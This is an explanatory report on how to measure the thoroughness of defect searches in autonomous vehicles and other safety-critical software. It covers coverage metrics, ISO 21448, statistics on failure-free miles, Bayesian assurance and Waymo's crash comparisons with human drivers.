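# Measuring how thoroughly developers have searched for defects in autonomous vehicles and other safety-critical systems

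## What would a measure of search thoroughness have to measure?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human driver. Its developer sets an operational design domain (ODD), which is the roads, weather, speeds and traffic in which the system should work. The developer looks for defects before each release, which is a version that goes into service. A defect is a flaw in the code, the training, the requirements or the description of the ODD that can cause a failure, and a failure is an unsafe event such as a crash or a near miss. Engineers expect some defects and have tests for them. Others are found only through a surprise, which is a situation or behaviour that neither the requirements nor the test plan covered. Regulators and passengers would like to know how thoroughly a developer has searched, and whether one developer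 has searched better than another. Makers of flight-control software face the same question, and much of the theory comes from research on software reliability that predates robotaxis.

Suppose two developers apply to run driverless taxis in the same city, and each reports five million simulated test scenarios and no open faults. The regulator learns little from this. One company may have simulated only a car cutting in from the left, at five million slightly different speeds and distances, while its rival varied the roads, the weather and the other road users. One may log every unexplained hard brake as a fault, while the other logs only collisions. The list of open faults can also be empty because nobody looked hard, since it includes only faults that someone found.

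### Effort, coverage, defects found and residual risk

Calling a system "tested" conflates four quantities: the developer's effort, the coverage of its tests, the defects they found and the remaining risk.

Effort is the easiest thing to count, in miles, scenarios, engineer-hours or money. But a count of scenarios (descriptions of a stretch of traffic) depends on how specific each one is. A logical scenario gives ranges for its parameters, such as a car cutting in at 30 to 60 km/h, 5 to 40 metres ahead. A concrete scenario fixes every value, so a few dozen logical scenarios can yield five million concrete ones. Many tests are also uninformative. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that approaches a green light at a distance and speed that let it pass without any change, so that a careful system and a reckless one both succeed.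 They also warn of the opposite error, in which a test method makes another car cut in so suddenly that no real vehicle could avoid it, and the crash reveals no defect.

Coverage is the share of a defined set, such as lines of code, requirements or scenarios, that tests have exercised. The percentage depends on how the set is defined. Ten tests at evenly spaced speeds give 100% coverage of a speed range divided into ten bands, but 10% if the same range is divided into a hundred. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) lists this arbitrary division among the weaknesses of coverage as a stopping rule (a criterion for deciding when testing is enough). The paper adds that even 100% coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown, because coverage shows which parts of the input space the tests reached but doesn't estimate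 how often the system will fail. A tester who considers a band covered after one passed test also assumes that the system behaves consistently. Li and colleagues tested eight open autopilots and found that most behaved inconsistently, so passing a hard test didn't guarantee passing an easier one.

It is not clear what counts as a single defect, so counting defects is a less direct measure than it looks. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, observed that programmers identify a fault by the change that removes it, and that countless different changes would have the same effect. Two teams debugging the same program may therefore report different sets of faults. Frankl and colleagues instead use "failure regions", sets of inputs that cause failure and that a single fix eliminates. Defects also differ enormously in how often they cause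 failures, so a team could fix hundreds of rarely triggered ones and leave the product about as dangerous as before. Zhao and colleagues cite E. Adams, who studied large IBM systems and found that over 60% of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which causes a failure about once in 5,000 years of normal operation.

Residual risk is the probability of failure, per mile, trip or scenario, that remains when testing stops. Defining it requires the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the situations the system meets in real use. Zhao and colleagues write the probability of failure per scenario as

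θ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

where x runs over all concrete scenarios in the ODD, I(x) is 1 if the system fails in x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the operational profile. If unlit cyclists turn up in one scenario in 100,000, and the system fails in a tenth of those, they add one in a million to θ.

Search thoroughness is none of these four. It is the probability that the search would find the defects that matter. A simple model, which Zhao and colleagues adapt from Frankl and colleagues, shows how it relates to effort and risk. Suppose the system has a single failure region, which real traffic hits with probability q per scenario. The developer runs t independent tests, each with probability d of landing in that region, and removes the region if any test fails. Then

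- probability that the search finds the defect = 1 − (1 − d)^t
- expected residual risk = q(1 − d)^t

Here t is the effort, and 1 − (1 − d)^t is the thoroughness. With five million tests and a d of one in a million, the probability of finding the defect is above 99%. With a d of one in a hundred million, it is about 5%. Two developers with these values of d could both report five million scenarios and no open faults. Thoroughness is hard to measure mainly because d depends on a defect that nobody yet knows about. The residual risk also depends on the starting quality q, so a developer with a well-built system can search badly and still leave less risk than a thorough rival whose system began with grave defects. A regulator needs to know the residual risk when deciding whether to license a vehicle, but would want to know the thoroughness when auditing a developer's methods.

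### Verification and validation

Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its specification, and validate it by checking that the specification fits the world. The difference matters because a surprise is often something the specification left out. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, gives the example of a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the sign is not in the specification. Tests derived from that specification will not contain the sign either, so the system can pass them all and still mishandle the sign on the road. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults that make a vehicle's electronics depart from their intended function, on the assumption that the intended function is itself safe.

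A specification or a training set can fall short even when a scene contains only ordinary objects. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares two scenes that each contain a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign. If the pole stands in the ground and someone is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker flips the sign to "slow". Any reasonable training set includes all three objects, but it may lack the combination, and there are so many rare combinations that their total risk stays large.

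Testing can miss a defect even when the specification is correct. Foretellix's *Estimating the residual risk of ADAS / AV*, a blog post from a company that sells testing tools, describes a hypothetical car that brakes too late for a cyclist because of a software bug. The bug appears only if the cyclist comes into view within a few seconds of the switch from manual to automated driving. A requirement to brake for cyclists would not have helped, because the test plan never combined a cyclist with a recent handover. A count of satisfied requirements reveals neither gaps in the specification nor gaps in the test plan, and a measure of thoroughness would have to reveal both.

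### Testing to find defects and testing to estimate risk

Frankl and colleagues distinguish two reasons for testing. In debug testing, testers probe for failures so that programmers can remove the causes. In operational testing, often called acceptance testing, they run the system on the mix of inputs it will receive in use and wait for failures to appear.

Only acceptance testing has to sample from the operational profile, and this sampling makes it possible to estimate risk. If t scenarios are drawn at random from real traffic and the system fails in k of them, then k/t estimates the failure probability θ. Zhao and colleagues give the example of 17 near misses in 500 on-road scenarios, or 3.4%. If a tester had instead picked the 500 hardest scenarios she could devise, the same 17 near misses would reflect her choices as much as the car's driving. She could correct for this by dividing the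 ODD into logical scenarios, estimating the failure probability θᵢ of each under real conditions, and weighting it by Opᵢ, the scenario's share of real traffic, so that θ = Σ θᵢ · Opᵢ. But these weights are themselves the operational profile, and Zhao and colleagues treat estimating it over a whole ODD, where new roads and roadworks keep changing it, as an open problem.

Most testers believe that hunting for bugs makes a product safer than testing it on random samples of real use. Followers of Cleanroom, a development method that generally did without debug testing, believed the reverse. Frankl and colleagues judged the empirical evidence on both sides inconclusive, and their model suggests that neither side can be right in general. Suppose an ODD has 100 logical scenarios, one of which hides a defect that causes failure in a tenth of its concrete cases, and the budget is 1,000 tests. A debug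 tester who gives every logical scenario ten tests has a 65% chance of finding the defect, however common the faulty scenario is in real traffic. If that scenario makes up a thousandth of traffic, 1,000 random samples have a less than 10% chance of finding the defect. If it makes up a tenth, they are almost certain to find it.

The regulator would have to ask both applicants how they chose their five million scenarios. If they chose them for difficulty, the regulator could not calculate a failure rate without weights that correct for that choice. Even a sound sample would not prove the absence of faults. Bertolino and Strigini caution in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* that only exhaustive testing can do that, and that testers often move arbitrarily from a finite series of results to a belief about reliability.

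### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 comes closest to making the search for surprises an explicit duty. It concerns hazards that arise although nothing has broken. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) groups their causes into incomplete requirements and technical limitations, such as the finite range of a sensor. ISO sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour:

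| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 2 | Area 1 |
| **Unknown** | Area 3 | Area 4 |

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) summarises the scheme: verification addresses area 2, the known hazardous scenarios, and validation addresses area 3, the unknown ones. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) for a pedestrian emergency brake, describes how scenarios move between the areas. When validation finds an unknown hazardous scenario, that scenario moves from area 3 to area 2, and engineers can then change the system or restrict its use. The aim is to shrink area 3 until its risk is acceptable.

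ISO provides no way to measure how much an area has shrunk. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, notes that the standard has no metric for the number and probability of hazardous scenarios and instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk. An area's size would be a poor guide anyway. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that it represents the number of scenarios and not their risk. A developer could therefore move a thousand scenarios out of area 3 and leave behind the one that carries most of the risk.

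In the end, the developer must show that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets its acceptance criteria, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) adds that field monitoring must continue after release. ISO's examples use letters in place of numbers. One acceptance criterion is a risk of one accident per X km. To argue that a criterion is met, the developer sets a separate "validation target", such as no hazardous behaviour in an endurance run of Y hours. Two developers could therefore both follow the standard and choose different values.

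### What real driving defects look like

Companies seldom publish their defect records, but two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and the industry foundation-run Autoware, have public ones. For *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) searched both systems' accepted code changes up to July 2019 for words such as "fix" and "fault", and two researchers labelled each change independently. They found 499 bugs. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), on diagnosing faults in heavy-vehicle software, draws on their classification.

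Only 140 of the 499 bugs directly affected driving. Wrong configuration caused 136, more than half of which stopped the software from building, and another 49 were errors in documentation. Faulty algorithms caused 139, and fixing one meant changing 104 lines of code on average. The planning component, which chooses the car's path and speed, had 135 bugs and perception had 83, although research on testing had concentrated on object detection. In one Autoware bug, the steering became unstable at the end of a planned route. Garcia and colleagues think many of the driving bugs were safety-critical, but bug reports explicitly mentioned safety or security in just five cases, so a developer who counted only bugs labelled as safety issues would have missed nearly all of the safety-critical ones.

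The sample contains only defects that someone found and fixed by changing the code. None of the 13 root causes is a gap in training data, the kind of defect that most concerns Koopman. Other projects have a different mix of defects. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), Tang and colleagues found 235 bugs in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The largest group, at 31%, concerned the interface with different car models.

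The two projects also illustrate the regulator's problem on a small scale. Apollo's records contain 100 driving symptoms and Autoware's 40. Garcia and colleagues warn against concluding that Apollo drives worse, since its developers may simply have put more work into finding and fixing such bugs. Later data support this caution. In the first study, planning accounted for 38% of Apollo's bugs and 16% of Autoware's. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,331 fixes made up to November 2023 and found the reverse order, with improvements to path planning making up 9% of the repair patterns in Apollo and 27% in Autoware. The categories differ somewhat, and the later study included only fixes confined to a single file. Chen and colleagues attribute Autoware's higher share to its larger planning module and its acceptance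 of more work from outside contributors, which are differences in how the projects operate and don't show which system is safer.

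## Do miles without a failure show that enough has been tested?

The most direct way to measure residual risk is to drive in ordinary traffic and count the failures. Zhao and colleagues treat such driving as random sampling from the operational profile, so nobody has to estimate scenario weights. Serious failures are rare enough that a developer may see none, and it must then work out how much it can conclude from their absence.

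### The rule of three

Suppose a vehicle has the same probability p of failing in every mile, and what happens in one mile has no effect on the next. Its chance of driving n miles without a failure is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = 2.996, so

upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a million miles without a failure puts the upper bound on the failure rate at three per million miles. To show that failures happen less than once per million miles, a developer needs three million miles without a failure. If one failure occurs, the required distance rises to 4.7 million miles, and a second failure raises it to 6.3 million.

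The 95% means that a vehicle with a failure rate above the bound would complete n miles without a failure less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular vehicle has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on how likely the vehicle was to be safe before the test. The rule also assumes that p stays constant, and Zhao and colleagues note that it may not when the developer updates the software or the environment changes.

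### How many miles would match human drivers?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this kind of reasoning to road deaths. It used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to the trade article *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

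A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would have a 95% chance of failing to drive that far without one. A fleet would need a fatality rate about one-thirteenth of the human rate to have an 80% chance of succeeding. Estimating a fleet's fatality rate to within 20% takes even more driving, because it requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Testing for less serious harms takes far less driving. Americans reported about 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower rate.

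Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. Developers would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, which would take existing fleets tens or hundreds of years. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation sets a much harder target, commonly requiring that an airliner's flight-control system have no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years of continuous operation for one system. A thousand copies running at once would still need more than 300 years.

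Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same limit with a different argument. They showed that an observer who starts with almost no information, then watches a system run for t hours without failing, should give it only about even odds of running for another t hours. A failure-free record therefore supports predictions about as far ahead as the record is long. They also found that other evidence, such as a careful development process or experience with similar products, was not strong enough to justify claiming a one-in-a-billion chance of failure.

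In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that redundancy does not remove the need for infeasible testing. If one program fails once in 10,000 hours and a second, separately written one fails once in 100,000, they should fail together about once in a billion hours, provided that their failures are independent. Testers cannot simply assume this independence, because separate teams make related mistakes. To measure it, they would have to observe how often both programs fail together, which requires the same infeasible testing.

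The problem is less severe for road vehicles. At an average of 30 mph, human drivers have a fatality rate of about one death per three million hours, roughly 330 times the aviation target. A large robotaxi fleet can drive enough miles for its fatality rate to be compared with that of human drivers, but only after the public has started riding in it.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The rule of three does not use anything the developer knew before the test drive, such as results from simulation or the record of a similar vehicle. Bayesian inference can include this knowledge in a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and then update the prior with the observed miles. But nobody can justify every detail of a prior. Zhao and colleagues describe conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the part of the prior that the evidence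 supports and uses the worst case for the rest.

For a run without failures, it works like this:

1. The assessor chooses the claim to test. Here it is that the fatality rate is no higher than the human rate, p* = 1.09 per 100 million miles.
2. The assessor states a partial belief, for example that there is a probability θ = 90% that the true rate is at or below ε, a tenth of the human rate.
3. Many distributions fit this belief, and the assessor finds the one that makes the claim look weakest. It puts the whole 90% exactly at ε, the least safe value that the belief allows, and the other 10% just above p*, where a bad vehicle is hardest to tell from an acceptable one.
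4. The assessor updates this distribution with n clean miles. The resulting confidence in the claim is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p*)^n]

In this example, confidence reaches 95% after about 76 million miles without a death, compared with 275 million under the rule of three. If the evidence supports a θ of only 50%, the requirement rises to 300 million miles, so a prior this weak doesn't reduce the miles needed. For the aviation target, the same 90% belief in a tenfold margin would reduce the requirement from three billion hours to about 830 million, which is still too many to test in practice.

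One way an optimistic prior can mislead is by being stronger than the evidence justifies. Suppose a developer claims 90% prior confidence when the evidence justified only 50%, and stops testing after 76 million miles without a failure. It has then earned 68% confidence, which leaves up to a 32% chance that the vehicle is more dangerous than a human driver.

The second error is harder to spot because it comes from the shape of the distribution. Suppose an assessor keeps the 90% belief but, to appear neutral, spreads the remaining 10% evenly over all failure rates from zero to one per mile. Nearly all of that doubt then falls on vehicles that would kill someone every few miles, which a short drive without a failure rules out. After 1,000 miles without a failure, this prior gives more than 99.9% confidence that the vehicle is safer than a human driver. Conservative inference prevents this error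 by placing the doubt just above p*, but it can't correct an unjustified θ. A thorough search for defects should raise θ, but the assessor still needs a way to judge by how much.

### What the largest published record shows

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, about the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. US rules require operators to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for most of its competitors.

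Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same areas, weighting the human figures towards the districts where its cars drive most. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, provides an independent check using about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers leave many small crashes unreported, while robotaxi operators had to report almost any contact. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and considered whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They judged that 78% of the incidents in their final sample, which also included other companies, were too minor to report.

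| Outcome | Source and miles | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | Waymo, 271.3 million | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo, 271.3 million | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any injury | Waymo, 271.3 million | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Cyclist injured | Waymo, 271.3 million | 9 | 65 | 86% (74–94%) |
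| Police-reportable crash | Teoh and colleagues, 50 million | 64 | 203 | 68% (60–75%) |
| Nonfatal injury | Teoh and colleagues, 50 million | 14 | 74 | 81% (68–89%) |
| Fatal crash | Teoh and colleagues, 50 million | 0 | 1.1 | Too few to tell |

The counts in Waymo's rows are calculated from its published percentages and differences. Their intervals assume that crashes follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, and treat the human benchmark as exact. Ignoring sampling error in the benchmark is reasonable because the benchmark draws on billions of miles, but the intervals also leave out its other errors. Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

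These data are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on surface streets in the areas where they operate. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Part of the benefit comes from cars that have nobody inside to be hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in police-reportable crashes were empty. Waymo responds that airbag deployments, which don't depend on passengers, have fallen by a similar proportion.

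The evidence is much weaker for smaller subsets of the data, such as a single city or type of crash. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but from only 8.6 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about two. A fleet just as safe as human drivers would have none over that distance 15% of the time. Teoh and colleagues found three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one. The interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could be much lower or much higher than the human one. Waymo's longer record has since given a much clearer estimate for cyclists.

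Deaths remain the main gap in the evidence. Human drivers in the study by Teoh and colleagues had about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had only about one in its 50 million miles. It had none, but by the rule of three, that record is compatible with a rate up to 2.7 times the human one. Waymo says that it still hasn't driven enough miles to judge fatalities separately. With so few fatal crashes, the result can depend on which ones are counted. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reported that in August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's comparisons include crashes regardless of fault. If a fleet were trying to show that it matches the national fatality rate, a single death of this kind would increase the miles it needs from 275 million to 435 million.

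### The case for judging by outcomes

Operators can argue that a regulator with figures like these has little reason to ask how thoroughly they searched for defects, because a crash rate directly measures harm to people, whatever methods the developer used. Waymo adds that its fleet drives millions of miles a week and regularly meets pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars and drivers running red lights. If it handled such situations badly, its crash rate would show it. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, similarly told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology on data from millions of miles rather than on one viral video.

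If a developer delays release until it has found almost every defect, human drivers will go on crashing in the meantime. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raised the possibility that cars released early would improve faster and save more lives overall, but it warned that a backlash after a crash could stop the industry altogether.

This argument is persuasive for a fleet that already has hundreds of millions of miles, but much weaker for a new one. Against Waymo's benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, a newcomer would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it was better than human drivers. Until then, a careful company and a careless one could have the same clean record, and their passengers and other road users would bear the risk. Waymo doesn't rely on crash outcomes alone. It says that it uses a safety case to decide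 before each release whether a system is safe enough, and that its crash comparison isn't meant to establish this. The crash data then serve as a check on whether that process worked.

Teoh and colleagues add that beating the human average does not make a vehicle "safe", because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. They also caution that their results may not apply to other companies or to places Waymo expands to next.

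### Failures and situations missing from the record

Crash rates omit unsafe behaviour that doesn't lead to a crash. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had documented Waymo cars driving past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 and reported no collisions. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the date on which Waymo said it was fully in place. The documented incidents were in Atlanta and Austin, where Waymo's crash data show no serious-injury crashes. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete.

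Mileage also provides little evidence about conditions in which the cars haven't driven. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and its 271.3 million miles provide almost no direct evidence about how the cars would handle a snowstorm, because none of its five areas gets much snow. The total doesn't reflect these gaps, because another million miles in Phoenix would add as much to it as a first million in Minneapolis.

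Even on familiar streets, a record of this length can miss situations that matter. By the rule of three, a situation that never arose in 271.3 million miles could still occur as often as once every 90 million miles. If it occurred that often and were always fatal, it alone would cause about as many deaths per mile as US drivers do.

Ordinary driving is also a slow way to find defects, because each defect is revealed only as often as it causes a failure. Suppose a fleet has twenty defects, each of which causes a fatal crash once in a billion miles. In 271.3 million miles, each has a 24% chance of causing a crash, so the developer would probably find about five. The developer could roughly estimate the total risk from the crashes, but fixing those five defects would remove only a quarter of it, and the other fifteen would still be unidentified.

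## Does covering more code or more scenarios mean finding more defects?

Ordinary driving reveals defects slowly, so developers also choose tests deliberately, in simulation and on test tracks. They need to know how much of the possible traffic those tests have reached. A self-driving car can receive an effectively infinite number of different inputs, and Tahir and Alexander (2020), in *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles*, explain that coverage criteria help testers choose among them and decide when to stop. Coverage can also be expressed as a percentage, which a regulator could compare between companies. But the percentage measures thoroughness only if test suites with higher coverage find more defects, and researchers have seldom checked whether they do.

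### What each kind of coverage counts

Take a small emergency-braking program. It brakes when an object is in the car's path and is either close or approaching fast.

- **Statement coverage** is the share of the program's instructions that at least one test runs. A single test in which the car brakes may run them all.
- **Branch coverage** is the share of outcomes that tests have produced at the points where the program chooses between two paths. Here it takes a second test, in which the car does not brake.
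- **Requirements coverage** is the share of written requirements that tests have checked. A developer who has tested 19 of 20 requirements has 95%.
- **Neuron coverage** applies to neural networks, which consist of many small units called neurons. It is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. If tests activate 800 neurons out of 1,000, it is 80%.
- **Scenario coverage** is the share of a list of scenario types, such as "cut-in" or "overtaking", that the tests include.
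- **Situation coverage** is the share of possible combinations of conditions. Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025), in *SCALOFT*, tested a simulated drone in a mine under five conditions with two values each, such as lit or dark and person present or absent. That gives 2⁵ = 32 situations, so tests of eight of them would give 25%.
- **ODD coverage** is the share of the conditions listed in the ODD, such as rain, darkness or roundabouts, that appear in the tests.

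Hawkins and Alexander (2019) explain in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* that neither code coverage nor requirements coverage reveals gaps in the specification. If nobody considered how the car should overtake an unusually wide vehicle, both scores can reach 100% without any test of that manoeuvre. Situation coverage might expose the gap, because someone has to list what the car could meet on the road. Hawkins and Alexander argue that analysts who build such a list are less likely to repeat the designers' wrong assumptions than testers who write test cases directly. The analysts will still make mistakes, but probably not the same ones as the designers.

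### Modified condition/decision coverage

The braking rule is a decision with three conditions: A (an object is in the path), B (it is close) and C (it is approaching fast). The program brakes if A ∧ (B ∨ C), meaning A and at least one of B and C. There are eight combinations of true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires the tester to show that each condition can change the decision by itself while the others stay the same. Four tests are enough:

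| Test | A: in path | B: close | C: approaching fast | Brakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The decision's outcome differs within each pair. A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests of this kind, compared with 2ⁿ to test every combination. Ten conditions need at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

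US, European and other regulators approve software for commercial aircraft under the DO-178C standard. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) describes how the standard divides software into levels from A, the most critical, to E. Level C software needs full statement coverage. Level B also needs tests that produce both outcomes of every decision, and level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, needs MC/DC as well. Developers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests ran. Code that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that serves no purpose.

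Even full MC/DC can leave a dangerous defect in the braking program. Suppose the programmer wrote "exclusive or" instead of "or", so that the car brakes if the object is close or approaching fast, but not if it is both. The program would still pass all four tests, and they would achieve full MC/DC, because the combination that causes the failure is one of the four that the tests left out. MC/DC also can't reveal that the rule is missing a fourth condition, such as a wet road. Hawkins and Alexander, citing research by Gay and colleagues, consider it very unwise to generate tests from coverage criteria alone.

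### Why code coverage says little about a trained network

A typical neural network performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions on every input. What it has learned is in its weights, the numbers it multiplies by, rather than in lines of code that a test can run or miss. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) cites a finding that one randomly chosen input achieved 100% code coverage. A developer can therefore meet DO-178C's targets for code structure with almost no testing of what the network has learned. The trained model also takes the place of detailed written requirements, so testers have no list to work through, and the paper concludes that developers can't meet the part of the standard that covers requirements coverage.

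One project shows how developers can work around these problems for less critical software. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) checked a network that reads airport signs against 23 objectives that apply at level C. The developers met 14 directly and four by testing the network model instead of the final executable code. They justified the other five by the design of the system around the network.

Researchers proposed neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage, but the evidence that it helps find defects is poor. *Towards Reliable AI* (Neelofar and Aleti, 2024) reports that several studies found no significant correlation between neuron-based measures and fault detection. Researchers have mostly evaluated these measures on adversarial inputs (inputs altered to fool the network), so the results concern the network's robustness more than its accuracy in normal use. Calculating neuron coverage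 also requires access to the network, which outside testers often lack.

### What 100% means for a scenario database

Many developers build their tests from recorded traffic, so a gap in the recordings can become a gap in the tests. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) proposed four metrics for finding such gaps and applied them to highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways with more than 40,000 km of driving. Treating each of over 100,000 vehicles in turn as the one under study yielded more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as "cut-in" and "approaching slower vehicle".

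Their first metric uses tags, which are labels for features of a scenario, such as "truck" or "vehicle at left side". It measures whether the database has at least n examples of every tag in every category:

coverage(n) = [1 / (n · |L| · |C|)] · Σ min(n, N(L, C))

|L| is the number of tags, |C| is the number of categories, and N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in a category that have a given tag. The sum runs over every pair of a tag and a category. The minimum prevents thousands of examples of one pair from making up for the absence of another.

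The 18 tags and ten categories form 180 pairs. De Gelder and colleagues found at least ten examples of each pair, so coverage is 100% for n = 10. Based on their published counts, it falls to about 97% for n = 100 and 88% for n = 1,000. The rarest pair, with 12 examples, is the studied vehicle changing lanes ahead of another vehicle while a nearby vehicle moves to the right.

This 100% score means the recordings contain ten examples of every item on a list the researchers wrote. None of the 18 tags describes weather or light, so a database with no night scenarios could still score 100%. The recordings also show people driving, so the score doesn't measure whether an automated car would pass or fail in the same scenarios.

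The other three metrics measure how much of the recorded driving the categories describe: the share of moments that belong to at least one scenario, the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in one, and a measure that combines time and vehicles. The ten categories described about 75% of moments. In the rest, the vehicle under study (the "ego vehicle") had no other vehicle near it, or none that fitted a category. De Gelder and colleagues could raise the share of moments described to 100% by adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle". They point out that two broad categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road", would also reach 100% while leaving out almost everything that matters. False detections can raise the share too, because a moment counts as described even if the software identifies the wrong scenario.

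According to De Gelder and colleagues, a useful coverage metric must yield a percentage, and 100% must be achievable in practice. They took both conditions from earlier research by Alexander and colleagues. A count of failures does not qualify because nobody knows how many failures there are.

### Estimating whether the list of categories is complete

A database can contain many examples of all ten categories and still lack an eleventh that nobody has thought of. The coupon collector's problem offers one way to estimate this risk. If cards are drawn at random from ten equally common kinds, it takes about 29 draws on average to see all ten, because the later draws are mostly repeats. If one kind is much rarer than the others, most of the draws usually come after all the other kinds have appeared.

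Hauer and colleagues applied this idea to driving in 2019, and Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, describe the method:

1. List the known categories and the share of scenarios in each.
2. Add an imaginary category with a small probability p, and scale down the others to make room for it.
3. Simulate drawing scenarios at random until every category has appeared, including the imaginary one. Repeat this many times.
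4. Find the number of draws that was enough in 95% of the simulations. If the real database has at least that many scenarios, conclude with 95% confidence that it contains every category at least as common as p.

When the imaginary category is by far the rarest, the rule of three applies again, and the database needs about 3/p scenarios, where p is the fraction of scenarios in that category. If the category makes up one scenario in 1,000, the database needs about 3,000 scenarios.

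Hauer and colleagues used artificial lists of 15 and 45 categories. Roßberg and colleagues instead had a neural network sort three-second scenes from highD into clusters of similar traffic. They trained it three times to produce different numbers of clusters and calculated how many scenarios each version would need:

| Categories | New category: 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
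| 15 (Hauer and colleagues) | 2,991 | 29,996 | 332,544 |
| 45 (Hauer and colleagues) | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| 64 clusters | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 clusters | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 clusters | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The figures for the clusters are approximate, because Roßberg and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations for each, far fewer than their formula called for.

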